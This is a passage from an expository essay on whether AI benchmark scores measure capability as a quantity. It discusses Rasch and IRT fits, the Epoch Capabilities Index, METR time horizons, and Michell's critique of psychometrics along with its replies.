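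Other researchers also use item-specific slopes. Ai2's *Fluid Benchmarking* fitted a two-parameter model to six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted item-response models to the results of 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

Ai2 found that two abilities, which it labels general reasoning and safety, dominated its 16 benchmarks, though it warns that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions. Scores on one of the benchmarks, WMDP, had a correlation of −.89 with reasoning. WMDP asks about dangerous knowledge and gives a model a higher score for not providing it, so more capable models score lower. No Rasch model with a single ability could fit WMDP together with reasoning tests. The baseline for Ai2's 79 per cent was fairly high, at 70 per cent, which came from assuming that a model does equally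 well on every question in a benchmark. The plain average did slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their results on withheld questions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The formula behind the index gives each benchmark its own slope, so it has the two-parameter form rather than the Rasch form. It also applies to benchmark averages, not individual items. The slope partly reflects how widely a benchmark's items vary in difficulty, because a wide spread flattens the curve of the average. Because the slopes differ, the order of benchmarks by difficulty can change from one model to another, as in the two-item example.

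The fit doesn't determine the unit or zero point, so the researchers set them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The published index then rescales the numbers. On the original scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. The researchers describe o1-mini as half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. This statement doesn't depend on the choice of unit or zero, just as a comparison of temperature differences doesn't.

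They also report that capability at the frontier rose steadily by about 0.55 units a year. If we replace each capability *C* with e<sup>*C*</sup> and adjust the formula to match, every predicted score stays the same, but capability now grows by 73 per cent a year. As with rods, the numbers depend on which arithmetical operation we use to represent the comparison. Even after we choose the operation, we need evidence that the units are evenly spaced, and the fit can't provide it because it assumes the curve that produces that spacing.

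Capability on this scale predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an *R*² of .85. METR's method uses the same S-shaped curve to convert success rates into horizons, so the agreement is not an independent check on the curve.

### Why accurate predictions don't establish additivity

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it cannot distinguish the logistic curve from any other increasing curve. A Rasch model can also achieve nearly the highest possible AUC when additivity fails. The earlier table in which model A's success rates were .10, .40 and .45 violates double cancellation, so no rescaling could make it additive. With equal numbers of attempts in every cell, even someone who knew all nine true rates could not achieve an AUC above .720, and a Rasch fit achieves .712.

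Predictions can also be accurate without depending much on the models' abilities. Truong and colleagues found that a significant part of their predictive power came from question difficulty alone, since they had about a thousand times as many questions as models. In another test, they replaced the estimated abilities with values predicted from training compute and still obtained an AUC of .82 on withheld models and questions. Because AUC changes so little when rough estimates replace the abilities, it is weak evidence that the abilities are spaced correctly.

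They also tested whether a model's average score on 50 questions could predict its answers to 50 others, reversing the usual aim of a random test. The average had an AUC of .5, against .78 for the Rasch estimate. This difference is not decisive, because the average assigns the same chance of success to every new question and so could not have distinguished a model's likely successes from its likely failures. The Rasch estimate had the advantage of coming with the difficulty of each question.

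Truong and colleagues also found that the two- and three-parameter models predicted no better than the Rasch model. They attribute this to having too few AI models, so it may not mean that the slopes are equal. They kept questions that as few as 30 AI models had answered. Even if the abilities of those 30 were known exactly and followed a standard normal distribution, the estimate of a slope of 1 would have a standard error of about 0.5, so slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 would be hard to tell apart.

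Desai and colleagues use Rasch-type fits to test whether pairs of benchmarks reflect a single ability. For each pair, they compare the AUC from one shared ability with the AUC from two separate ones. A higher AUC with two abilities is evidence against a single ability, but both fits assume additivity, so the comparison does not test that assumption.

No published study appears to have tested double cancellation on language models' answers. The closest work, *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), applies Rasch methods to language models that rate hate speech. It follows the principle that data must fit the Rasch model, and it treats misfit as information about the items or raters. Its diagnostics detect departures from the Rasch formula, whereas a cancellation test would check whether any additive formula could fit the data.

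### How the choice of models affects the scale

If the Rasch model held for all AI models, the difference in difficulty between two items would be the same whichever models took them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cautions that item parameters depend on the population used to estimate them. This dependence is harmless if a different average ability only moves the zero point, but a change in the gaps between items would contradict the Rasch model. Researchers could check for such a change by estimating difficulties separately from weak and strong AI models, much as Perline and colleagues did with their score groups.

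Small samples of models make such checks difficult, and related models reduce the effective sample further. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed.

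Even with enough data, some items may favour particular families of models, which psychometricians call *differential item functioning*. Zheng and Yang screened such items out of five benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, distinguishes differential item functioning from overall differences between developers. An item functions differently only if equally able models from different developers have different chances of passing it. Suppose an item has difficulty 0 for one developer's models and 1 for another's. A model with ability 1 then has a 73 per cent chance of solving it if it comes from the first developer, and a 50 per cent chance if it comes from the second. With ten such models from each developer, this 23-point gap is barely larger than its standard error, so it would probably not be detectable in the matrix.

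The fit behind the Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar pattern at the level of benchmarks. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Comparisons between these families therefore depend on which benchmarks are used, which violates specific objectivity.

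Scales built from different groups' ratings can also closely match in order but differ in their intervals. Sachdeva and Boudol built one hate-speech scale from human ratings and another from the ratings of nine language models. The two scales ordered the comments similarly (rank correlation .916), but the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale than on the human one.

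## Whether capability is a quantity: Michell's critique

The two hate-speech scales agreed on the order of the comments but not on the gaps between them. One scale may be wrong about the gaps, or the attribute may have no gaps of definite size. The *quantity hypothesis* is the empirical claim that an attribute has additive structure, not just order. Joel Michell, who named the Rasch paradox, has argued since the 1990s that psychologists built their science of mental measurement on this hypothesis without testing it.

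In the traditional vocabulary that Michell (1997) uses, a quantity is an attribute such as length, and the length of a particular rod is a magnitude of that quantity. A real number can express the ratio between any two magnitudes of the same quantity. Measuring the rod means finding the ratio of its length to a unit. Michell (2020) traces this conception from Aristotle and Euclid to Hölder's axioms of 1901.

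His argument has four premises:

1. Whether an attribute is a quantity is an empirical question.
2. Psychometricians, the researchers who design and analyse mental tests, assumed that abilities, traits and attitudes are quantities and never seriously tested this.
3. They adopted a definition of measurement that hid the omission.
4. A science is pathological if its mainstream accepts an untested central hypothesis and ignores or hides the fact that it is untested.

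The first three closely match the theses that Michell (1997), in *Reply to Kline, Laming, Lovie, Luce and Morgan*, defended against his early critics.

### From order to quantity

In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Michell (2000) points out that some structures, such as kinship and grammar, aren't additive. He therefore divides measurement into two tasks. The *scientific task* is to devise a test whose result depends on whether the attribute is a quantity. The *instrumental task* is to devise a procedure for estimating amounts of the attribute, such as an exam with a marking scheme. If researchers complete only the instrumental task, their numbers measure the attribute only if the untested hypothesis that it is a quantity is true.

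*Thorndike's Credo*, a later paper of Michell's, uses the term "psychometrician's fallacy" for the inference that an attribute is quantitative because it is ordered. An example is concluding that students have different amounts of mathematical ability because some are better at mathematics than others. The claim that all ordered attributes are quantitative follows from a maxim of the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who wrote in 1918 that everything that exists exists in some amount. Anyone who accepts the maxim may expect to extract interval scales from data that contain only order.

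The inference fails because a quantity requires more than an order. If C is better than B and B is better than A, the gap between B and C may be twice the gap between A and B or half of it, or there may be no fact about how the gaps compare. An army ranks majors above captains and captains above lieutenants, but a major doesn't have some multiple of a captain's rank.

Michell adds that test answers don't supply a complete order. One person clearly does better than another if they solve everything the other solves and more, but many pairs of people can't be ranked this way, just as dominance leaves many pairs of AI models unranked. Michell doesn't claim to know that abilities aren't quantities, but he thinks that, before either hypothesis is tested, partially ordered levels of ability are as plausible an explanation of such answers as amounts of ability.

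### What "pathological" means

Michell calls a science "pathological", in a technical sense, when scientists accept a hypothesis without seriously trying to test it and then ignore or disguise that failure. Accepting an untested hypothesis is common and often innocent, because scientists may wrongly think that the question isn't empirical or may not yet know how to test it. If they admit that the hypothesis is untested, the science is still working normally, since someone can correct the error.

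Michell compares the pathological case to a crossword solver who ignores the clue, writes "quantitative" in the first twelve-letter space, and then pastes a new clue that fits over the old one. The new clue stands for S. S. Stevens's definition of measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events by rule. Under that definition every marking scheme measures something, so the scientific task disappears.

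Stevens combined his definition of measurement with *operationism*, the doctrine that a concept means only the operations used to apply it. If "mathematical ability" means the score on a certain test, it is numerical by definition. But psychometricians also use ability to explain scores. A theory that scores rise in proportion to ability assumes that ability is a quantity separate from the test, and a definition cannot establish whether that assumption is true.

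Until 1964, psychologists could say that nobody knew how to test for additive structure in attributes that cannot be joined end to end. Conjoint measurement then provided a way, yet psychometrics courses and textbooks continued to leave it out. Michell concludes that psychometricians had ignored the scientific task of testing for this structure, not postponed it. In his 1999 book *Measurement in Psychology*, he argues that they did so because the language of measurement brought psychologists scientific standing and a market for their tests. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) extends this conclusion to item response theory.

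The explanation of motives is the most speculative part of Michell's case, but the rest doesn't depend on it, because people's motives don't affect whether the hypothesis has been tested. Michell accepts that mental tests can still be good predictors, so his criticism doesn't make them useless.

### The defence: testing several assumptions at once

In *Why psychometrics is not pathological*, Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh concede part of Michell's complaint. They agree that it applies to classical test theory, the older approach, because no data could contradict that theory's definition of a person's true score as the average over endless imaginary repetitions of the test.

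They deny that it applies to item response theory. A typical item response model assumes that ability is a continuous quantity, that only one ability affects the answers, and that a curve of a certain shape relates ability to the chance of a correct answer. Together, these assumptions lead to predictions, and researchers regularly reject models whose predictions fail. This doesn't test the quantity assumption separately, but philosophers of science have long held that no hypothesis can be tested on its own (the *Quine–Duhem thesis*). Adopting a hypothesis to derive predictions from it is also different from accepting it as true. Other models of the same general type sort people into unordered classes, so the method doesn't require assuming a quantity.

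They also argue that ability could be a quantity and still fail the cancellation tests. Suppose a question leads some very able people to look for a subtler answer than the one the examiner wants. That question might be harder than another for able people but easier for less able people, which violates additivity. Success on it could still rise with ability, so it would give information about a real quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh add that slopes can take any value on a continuous range, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if all items had exactly the same slope. On this view, double cancellation is a useful check in special cases and not a condition that every measurement must meet.

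Hood (2013) defends psychometricians by looking at their practice. They compare rival statistical models, estimate abilities and debate whether to study individuals instead of populations, and Hood finds no disregard for evidence in any of this.

### Michell's answer

Michell replied in 2004 that he had accused psychometricians, not their statistical models. He also read the physicist Pierre Duhem differently, arguing that although every prediction depends on background assumptions, a scientist who doubts only one of them can blame a failed prediction on it. He therefore checked six textbooks to see whether psychometricians ever blame the assumption that ability is a quantity. The textbooks attributed poor fit to causes such as several abilities, unequal slopes or answers that depend on one another, but never to that assumption. They also didn't list it among the assumptions of the theory.

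Michell also argued that a model's good fit to test data is weak evidence that an attribute is quantitative. Test builders discard items that fit badly, and attributes that are only ordered can produce data that fit well. Michell had written attitude statements with a purely ordinal structure, and people's responses fitted a strict, error-free statistical model almost perfectly. Other researchers found that items based on Jean Piaget's stages of development, which are ordered but not quantitative, fitted the Rasch model. A serious test must therefore use predictions that depend on quantity and not just on order, such as the cancellation conditions.

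Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that a failed cancellation test doesn't refute the quantity hypothesis, because unequal slopes could cause the failure. But a successful fit supports the hypothesis only if an attribute that is only ordered would probably have fitted worse, and Michell's examples suggest that it often wouldn't. Cancellation in a large table would be better evidence, especially if additivity is as unlikely to arise by coincidence as Borsboom and Mellenbergh think.

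### Claims, tests and concealment in AI evaluation

Some people who score AI models don't claim to measure a quantity. Perrier calls a capability score with meaningful intervals hypothetical, and some benchmark builders report only observed performance. Others do make the claim. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, rate test items on 18 dimensions of capability and knowledge. The level of an item is

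*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*),

where *p* is the estimated share of the world's population that would solve it, and the base *B* is set separately for each dimension. With a base of 10, an item that 10 per cent of people would solve is at level 1, one that 1 per cent would solve is at level 2, and one that 0.1 per cent would solve is at level 3. Romero and colleagues take these levels as ratio scales and cite Stevens.

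The levels describe how rare success is among people, but equal steps in rarity need not be equal steps in capability. If human ability follows a bell curve, the three items sit about 1.28, 2.33 and 3.09 standard deviations above the average. The second step is then about three quarters the size of the first, although the data and the order of the items are the same. Romero and colleagues checked how well a language model could estimate one population's success rates from another's. Those checks test the success rates, but not the spacing of the levels.

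Epoch AI's capability index is a second case. Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that Epoch's explanatory notes present the index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are. But the index's intervals come from the S-shaped curve it assumes. Lewis cites the index's founding paper, which compared that curve with a straight line cut off at the top and bottom. The two accounted for 86.4 and 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores, so the data barely distinguish them. Yet if three models score 50, 73 and 88 per cent on a benchmark, they are equally spaced on the S-shaped curve, while on the straight line the second gap is only about two thirds of the first.

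Neither group tested whether capability is a quantity, and no published study appears to have applied the cancellation conditions to language models' answers. Michell's second premise therefore applies to AI evaluation, at least where researchers claim to measure amounts.

Concealment is harder to show. Romero and colleagues borrow the label "ratio scale" from Stevens, as Michell says psychometricians did, but they publish the formula that produces the levels. Epoch published the comparison that weakens the case for its curve. Perrier and Lewis discuss the problem openly, and one reader commented under Lewis's post that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him, though that is only one person's impression. By Michell's definition, a field that admits it hasn't tested a hypothesis isn't pathological.

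### Which complaints about AI scores depend on Michell

A graph of AI progress can show whether progress is speeding up only if one unit on its vertical axis always stands for the same improvement. Lewis argues that no existing score has such units. He describes two steps from a score to a conclusion, first from the score to whatever the test measures and then from that to what people care about. These steps can preserve the order of the scores even if each link is loose, but they preserve the intervals between scores only if both links are almost exact.

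His argument about the assumed curve depends on Michell's first premise, because the curve can space the models wrongly only if their correct spacing is something to discover. If "capability" just meant the index score, the curve would be part of the definition, and the spacing could not be wrong.

His argument about validity doesn't depend on the premise. If a benchmark fitted the Rasch model and passed every cancellation test, it would have real intervals, but they would be intervals in the ability to answer that kind of question. Lewis calls this "the right ruler for the wrong thing". Even if the quantity hypothesis were true, a model could double its odds of answering mathematics questions correctly without becoming twice as good at mathematics.

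Another of Lewis's arguments conflicts with the view that capability is merely ordered. METR's time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, the step between these two models would be larger than all the progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd. (With the horizon at 80 per cent success, the step is still about 40 per cent of all earlier progress.) But someone who thinks capability has only an order cannot say that the latest step was smaller than all the earlier progress combined. Lewis accepts that people can roughly compare the sizes of gaps, which is more than an order allows. His example is therefore a reason to doubt that minutes are the right scale, but it doesn't show that there is no right scale.

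Lewis's possible explanation for why both Epoch's index and METR's horizons began to rise faster in 2024 also presupposes a true rate of progress that tests can distort. He suggests that the tests may have produced the apparent acceleration. Benchmarks released since then separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that developers were training new models to do. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since slopes would also look steeper if the newer benchmarks were simply more discriminating and the index had correctly accounted for that.

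Tom Sühr and his co-authors raise a different objection. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that designers calibrate intelligence and personality tests on a particular human population, and that the scores may mean something else for language models. To compare the two groups, the test must have *measurement invariance*:

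*F*(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ = *y*).

Here *X* stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, *g* for the group, and *F* for the distribution of answers. The condition is that people and language models with the same level of the trait must have the same probability of giving each answer. This objection is independent of Michell's, because a trait could be a quantity in humans and fail the condition, and a trait whose levels are only ordered could satisfy it.

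Sühr and colleagues do share Michell's demand for tests that could fail. In their example, a study finds that a language model's average personality scores are close to human averages. Personality questionnaires score some items in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to every question also scores near the middle. The result would look human whether or not the model had a personality. Such a study does not test whether the trait exists in the model at all, which has to be established before asking about the trait's structure.

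Their proposed remedy, however, runs into Michell's criticism. To check for invariance, they recommend factor analysis with the equation

*X*<sub>*i*</sub> = α<sub>*i*</sub> + λ<sub>*i*</sub>ξ + ε<sub>*i*</sub>,

where the expected answer to item *i* rises by λ<sub>*i*</sub> for each extra unit of the trait. This treats the trait as having units. They say that the relation need not be a straight line, but any other curve with a fixed formula would raise the same question. New tests designed for AI could therefore be invariant across models and still rest on the untested hypothesis.

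### Trendler's objection, and what changes with machines

In *Measurement Theory, Psychology and the Revolution That Cannot Happen* (2009), Günter Trendler is more pessimistic than Michell. He argues that psychologists cannot manipulate and control mental phenomena well enough to apply measurement theory to them. If he is right, psychologists would have an excuse for not running the tests, but no right to claim that they measure anything.

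An example from Michell shows where control matters. Three people of increasing ability, A, B and C, work on equivalent tasks at three levels of motivation. If A at level 2 does as well as B at level 1, and B at level 3 does as well as C at level 2, then A at level 3 should do as well as C at level 1. Michell supposes that nothing else affects performance. But nobody can set a person's motivation to level 2, keep it there, or confirm that another person is at the same level. People also tire and remember earlier questions. If the prediction fails, any of these problems could be the reason.

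Testers have much more control over AI models than over people. They can run identical copies, restart each copy before every question and repeat the experiment thousands of times. Lewis notes that models don't tire and that disabling parts of them raises fewer moral problems than experiments on people. Sühr and colleagues add that researchers can change the order of the answer options and observe the effect on the same model. They can also make models' knowledge more alike by holding the training data fixed or by giving every model extra training on the test task.

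Michell's experiment then becomes practical, with parameter count in place of ability and the computation budget per answer in place of motivation. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters and a medium budget solves as many items as one with 3 billion and a low budget, and the 3-billion model with a high budget matches a 9-billion model with a medium one. If size and budget contribute additively, the 1-billion model with a high budget should match the 9-billion model with a low one. If no existing model gives a required match, developers can train one of intermediate size.

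A successful test would show that size and budget contribute additively to success on those items, but not that capability is a quantity, because nobody can set capability directly. A developer who triples the number of parameters may simultaneously change what the model knows, how well it follows instructions and how long an argument it can keep track of. Two models could then solve equally many items with different mixtures of these abilities. If the prediction failed, capability might not be a quantity, or the change in size might have altered several abilities in different proportions. Equalising the models' knowledge would rule out some of these explanations, but researchers would have to judge from the models' answers whether their knowledge was equal.

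Physicists could not set temperature directly either, so they heated things and watched several kinds of thermometer. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands quite evenly as it warms, so thermometers that agree at two fixed points disagree slightly in between. But the readings were close enough for physicists to treat heating as a change in one attribute and to correct the instruments against one another. Lewis doubts that AI scores agree this well, because Epoch's index has risen roughly in a straight line while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Taking the logarithm of the horizon brings the two much closer, but it doesn't show whether equal differences in capability correspond to equal differences in the horizon or in its logarithm.

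Experimenters also differ in how much they can control. Only a frontier developer can retrain its own largest models at chosen sizes, and each extra size is expensive. Outside researchers can run the whole experiment on small models, but additivity among small models wouldn't guarantee additivity among the large ones whose scores people most want to interpret.

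## Whether the axioms are the right standard

Experiments on models of controlled size are worth running only if the axioms are a reasonable test of measurement, and critics of the representational theory doubt that they are. Some object that noisy data never satisfy exact axioms. Others think the theory misdescribes how scientists measure things, or that it has made little difference to how they do it. Under a rival standard, a score only has to predict performance.

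### Exact axioms and noisy data

An axiom read literally fails if a single observation contradicts it. Suppose that in each of ten classes model A solves 62 per cent of items and model B solves 60 per cent, and a tester gives each model 100 attempts per class. Independence holds, because A is better in every class. But A's observed rate would be at least as high as B's in all ten classes in only about one in a hundred such experiments, so the tester would almost always reject a true axiom.

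The usual reply is to apply the axioms to the probabilities behind the results. Stochastic transitivity does this for votes, and Karabatsos's method does it for tables of success rates. Statisticians call the general approach *order-constrained inference*. It tests whether any set of probabilities that satisfies the axioms could plausibly have produced the data. For A and B, the answer would usually be yes. The reply is good, but it makes the axioms harder to refute, because the results of a small experiment are compatible with a wide range of probabilities. A tester who reports that the axioms passed should also report how large a violation the experiment could have detected.

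Another reply is to build imprecision into the axioms, as Luce did for tones that a listener cannot tell apart. His axioms assume that the smallest noticeable difference is the same for every comparison, but Baccelli points out in *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint* (2018) that this assumption can fail too. On a leaderboard, it fails when models have different numbers of votes. Suppose one model is definitely better than another only if the ranges around their ratings don't overlap. Three established models have ratings of 1520 ± 3, 1510 ± 3 and 1500 ± 3, and a new model with few votes has 1510 ± 15. Each established model is definitely better than the next, but the new one is not definitely better or worse than any of them. No single threshold allows this, because the top and bottom models would have to be more than two thresholds apart, and the new model could not be within one threshold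 of both. Giving each model its own margin does allow it.

*Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?* quotes the psychologist Norman Cliff, who wrote in 1993 that test data contain too much error to give compelling evidence of interval scales. Testers of AI models can average out much of this error by repeating each item, but repetition does not remove the systematic effects of a prompt or a scaffold.

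### Observations that already depend on theory

Under the representational theory, researchers start with observed relations and then check whether numbers match them. In *Two Myths of Representational Measurement*, Tal (2021) denies that researchers can work out the structure of things from data without presupposing that the things are quantifiable. He also denies that matching such a structure is the only way to justify numbers. In *On the interpretation of the measurement equation*, Giordani and Mari likewise give a fundamental role to models of the object and of the quantity.

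This criticism applies well to AI scores. Even the claim "A solved this item" depends on a prompt, an answer key and software that extracts the answer. Perrier therefore distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as a raw benchmark score, from the measurement outcome, such as an inferred capability, and links the two with a statistical model.

Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, accepts Tal's description of physics but denies that the mathematics depends on either myth. Some of the mathematical results start from numerical data. For instance, if the numbers that people in an experiment assign to sounds meet certain conditions, researchers can derive an ordering of the gaps between the sounds.

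Benchmarks could take the place of the people. Suppose three benchmarks give models A, B and C these scores:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Benchmark 2 | 40 | 75 | 88 |
| Benchmark 3 | 60 | 85 | 94 |

The gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C on all three benchmarks, although the sizes of the gaps differ. This is some evidence that the first gap really is larger, but percentages bunch together near 100, so the benchmarks may show the same pattern only because they all have the same maximum score.

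A test that depends on a theory is circular only if the theory assumes what the test is meant to establish. Marking an answer right or wrong requires an answer key, but not the assumption that capability is additive. A cancellation test on success rates is therefore not circular, as long as the item classes don't come from a Rasch fit, which assumes additivity.

Another response is to drop the requirement that the relations be visible in the data. *The Conventionality of Real Valued Quantities* favours reading the theory's structures as *property spaces*, which describe relations between the levels of a quantity rather than between particular observations. This suits physics, where established theories connect quantities to observations. AI capability has no such theory yet, so this reading leaves open how anyone would learn the structure.

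### A library of theorems

The complaint that the theory misdescribes measuring does not apply if the theory was never meant to describe it. Heilmann (2015), in *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, proposes treating the theory as a library of theorems about when numbers can represent qualitative relations, including relations among imaginary or idealised things.

One use for such a library is what Heilmann calls "backwards engineering". When numbers are already in use, researchers can use the theorems to identify which relations would have to hold for the numbers to make sense, then investigate whether they do. Economists, for example, were using discount rates, which reduce the value of future benefits, decades before anyone gave axioms for them.

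The Epoch Capabilities Index is a natural candidate for applying the cancellation axioms, which give conditions that would justify treating its scores as an interval scale. But using the theory as a collection of theorems to draw on doesn't settle whether real tables of models and items meet those conditions.

Rizza rejects Heilmann's picture because it separates the theorems from the experiments that prompted them. He also objects that it overlooks numerical rules more complicated than a single homomorphism. The psychologist Clark Hull, for example, studied how well rats solve problems, and his work suggests this formula:

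performance = (food deprivation + size of reward) × prior learning.

A similar formula for AI systems might be (training + thinking time) × tools. Suppose system X has 1 for training and 4 for tools, while system Y has 3 and 2. With no thinking time, Y leads by 6 to 4. If both get a thinking time of 3, X leads by 16 to 12. No additive formula allows this reversal, because the thinking time would add the same amount to both scores. Researchers can therefore keep looking for a scale after a test of additivity fails, since other formulas have their own testable conditions.

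Baccelli holds that the theory is about whether something can be measured, not how to measure it. For example, mathematicians can prove by contradiction that suitable numbers exist whenever Luce's threshold axioms hold. That proof gives no procedure for finding the numbers, but researchers can still test the axioms to learn whether suitable numbers exist. AI evaluators, by contrast, have many procedures for producing numbers but few tests of whether those numbers represent anything.

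Some critics also regard the theory as a set of rules that permits only a few kinds of scale. Larroulet Philippi (2021), whose argument Rizza discusses, wants to allow scales between ordinal and interval. Suppose researchers know only that a point higher on a benchmark represents at least as much added capability as a point lower down. If three models score 50, 70 and 90, the second gap in capability is at least as large as the first. If they score 50, 75 and 90, the researchers can't tell which gap in capability is larger.

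Rizza replies that measurement theorists already study such scales, and that what looks like a rule about which scales are allowed is a theorem with conditions. The mathematicians Theodore Alper and Louis Narens considered attributes that form a continuum, in which no level differs structurally from any other and fixing finitely many values determines the whole scale. They proved that only three kinds of scale are possible for such attributes: the kind used for length, the kind used for temperature in Celsius, and one on which the zero point is free but the unit can change only by certain factors, such as doubling or halving. Baccelli notes that no known measurement procedure produces a scale of the third kind. A finite set of models isn't a continuum, so the theorem doesn't require capability scales to be any of the three kinds.

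### The revolution that never happened

Cliff complained in 1992 that conjoint measurement was a revolution that never happened, because hardly any psychologists used it. The statistician Shalizi likewise says that the theory turned questions about test validity into scientific problems, and that psychologists conspicuously failed to take them up. Trendler later called conjoint measurement "practically useless", according to an abstract reproduced in *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*. He argued that nobody can determine the magnitudes of derived quantities without other quantities to indicate them. AI researchers at least have candidates for such indicators, including parameter count and training compute.

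Narens and Luce answered Cliff in 1993. In a remark that Baccelli quotes, they described a further revolution within the theory, as its main interest moved from proving that numerical representations exist to studying how much they can vary. This shift is a sign of mathematical progress, but it doesn't answer the complaint that few psychologists used the theory.

Rizza's better evidence of influence comes from experiments on hearing. When people produced a sound midway in loudness between two others, the result depended on which of the two they heard first, so researchers had to drop the axiom that order makes no difference. In 1996 Narens published axioms for experiments in which people rate the loudness of sounds against a reference sound. Experimenters then tested his central condition, and it held.

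The theory can also restrict which laws are possible. Suppose that a model's time horizon *h* depends only on its training compute *C*, and that changing the unit of compute changes the horizon only by a constant factor. Luce proved in 1959 that such a relation must be a power law:

*h* = *rC*<sup>*s*</sup>.

Increasing compute tenfold would then always multiply the horizon by the same factor. But the law *h* = *r*(*C* − *C*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*s*</sup>, with a fixed threshold *C*<sub>0</sub>, doesn't meet the condition, because *C*<sub>0</sub> is an amount of compute. The theorem therefore helps only if researchers have reason to think that the law contains no such constant.

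Psychologists' neglect of the axioms is weak evidence against them. But people measured lengths and weights successfully long before anyone wrote down axioms for them, so the lack of an axiomatic basis doesn't show that a score measures nothing. Those measurements had a large body of other evidence behind them, such as geometry and reliable balances, and AI scores have much less.

### What accurate forecasts support

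A company choosing a model to handle customer requests wants to know which model will resolve more of them, and may not care whether capability is a quantity. If benchmark scores predict which model will resolve more requests, they are useful even without a homomorphism from capability to numbers.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, calls this *predictive validity*. It warns that forecasts need to be checked against a trustworthy outcome, and that something as broad as general intelligence often lacks one. Arena ratings are one option, but the votes behind them may not be a good criterion of quality. The company avoids this problem because resolved requests are the outcome it cares about.

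Accurate forecasts support some claims about scores better than others:

| Claim | Are accurate forecasts enough? |
|---|---|
| A will probably do better than B on new tasks of this kind | Yes |
| A will solve about 70 of the next 100 such tasks | Yes |
| The expected number of solved tasks has doubled from 20 to 40 | Yes, for those tasks |
| The capability gap between A and B has halved | No |
| Progress in capability has doubled its pace | No |

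Suppose the leading model scored 50 per cent last year and its rival 30, and this year they score 95 and 85. The gap has halved from 20 percentage points to 10, but in log-odds it has grown from 0.85 to 1.21. Anyone can convert one set of numbers into the other and make the same forecasts, so forecast accuracy is no reason to prefer either scale. The difference in correct answers halved, but whether the difference in capability shrank or grew depends on the scale.

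The measured pace of progress also depends on the scale. If the best score rises from 20 to 30 per cent in one year and to 50 in the next, the yearly gain doubles in percentage points but grows by only 57 per cent in log-odds. A claim in hours or dollars, such as "the time horizon has doubled", can avoid this difficulty if it keeps to those units.

A defender of interval scores could reply that scientists often choose scales because they make laws simple. If one spacing of capability gave simple relations with many independent outcomes, that would be a reason to prefer it. This is a fair argument, but it holds only if the same spacing gives simple relations across outcomes whose scores don't all depend on one assumed curve.

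Forecasts also don't establish what causes scores. *Validity* gives the example of two theories that imply the same correlations among four benchmarks. Suppose scores on the first two benchmarks correlate at .64, as do scores on the last two, and every other pair correlates at .32. Two abilities that correlate at .5 would produce this pattern if one correlated at .8 with each of the first two benchmarks and the other at .8 with each of the last two. So would a general ability that affects all four benchmarks and an independent ability for each pair, if every benchmark correlated at about .57 with the general ability and with its pair's ability.

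These theories can predict different effects from new training. If there are two abilities, improving only the first leaves the last two scores unchanged, whereas if there is a general ability, improving it raises all four. A forecast based on past models may therefore fail for a model trained differently. It may also fail once developers train for the benchmark itself, since that can raise the score without improving performance elsewhere.

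### Perrier's programme for AI

Perrier proposes combining the representational theory with statistical methods for inferring hidden traits and with metrology, the science of instruments and units. The philosopher Erik Angner has argued that endorsing both the representational theory and psychometrics leads to inconsistency. Vessonen, in *Psychometrics versus Representational Theory of Measurement*, replies that each covers only part of measurement, so researchers can accept both.

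Perrier's most specific proposal is that every claim about a measurement should come with a four-part declaration. Two familiar scores show how this would work:

| What to declare | Number of items solved | Epoch Capabilities Index, read as an interval scale |
|---|---|---|
| The things and their observed relations | Models, ordered by how many items they solve on one benchmark with fixed settings | Models, with an observable comparison of the gaps between them, which nobody has supplied |
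| The numerical structure | Real numbers and their order | Real numbers and the order of their differences |
| The assignment of numbers | Each model's count | Each model's fitted capability |
| The changes that preserve the information | Any strictly increasing transformation | A new unit and a new zero point |

The declaration doesn't make a score valid, but it reveals when an essential part is missing.

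Perrier also defines an *AI observable* as a measurable function φ from the possible states of an AI system to the real numbers. "Measurable" here means that, for any range of values, the available observations can distinguish the states that φ places in that range from all other states. If testers see only outputs, a function that gives different numbers to two systems with identical outputs isn't measurable.

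Perrier suggests that this definition could expose vague notions such as "understanding", which researchers would first have to turn into measurable functions. But the requirement is weak if testers can tell apart all the systems on a finite list, because every function on that list is then measurable, even one unrelated to capability. The definition lets researchers use probability theory, but they still need other evidence that a function represents capability.

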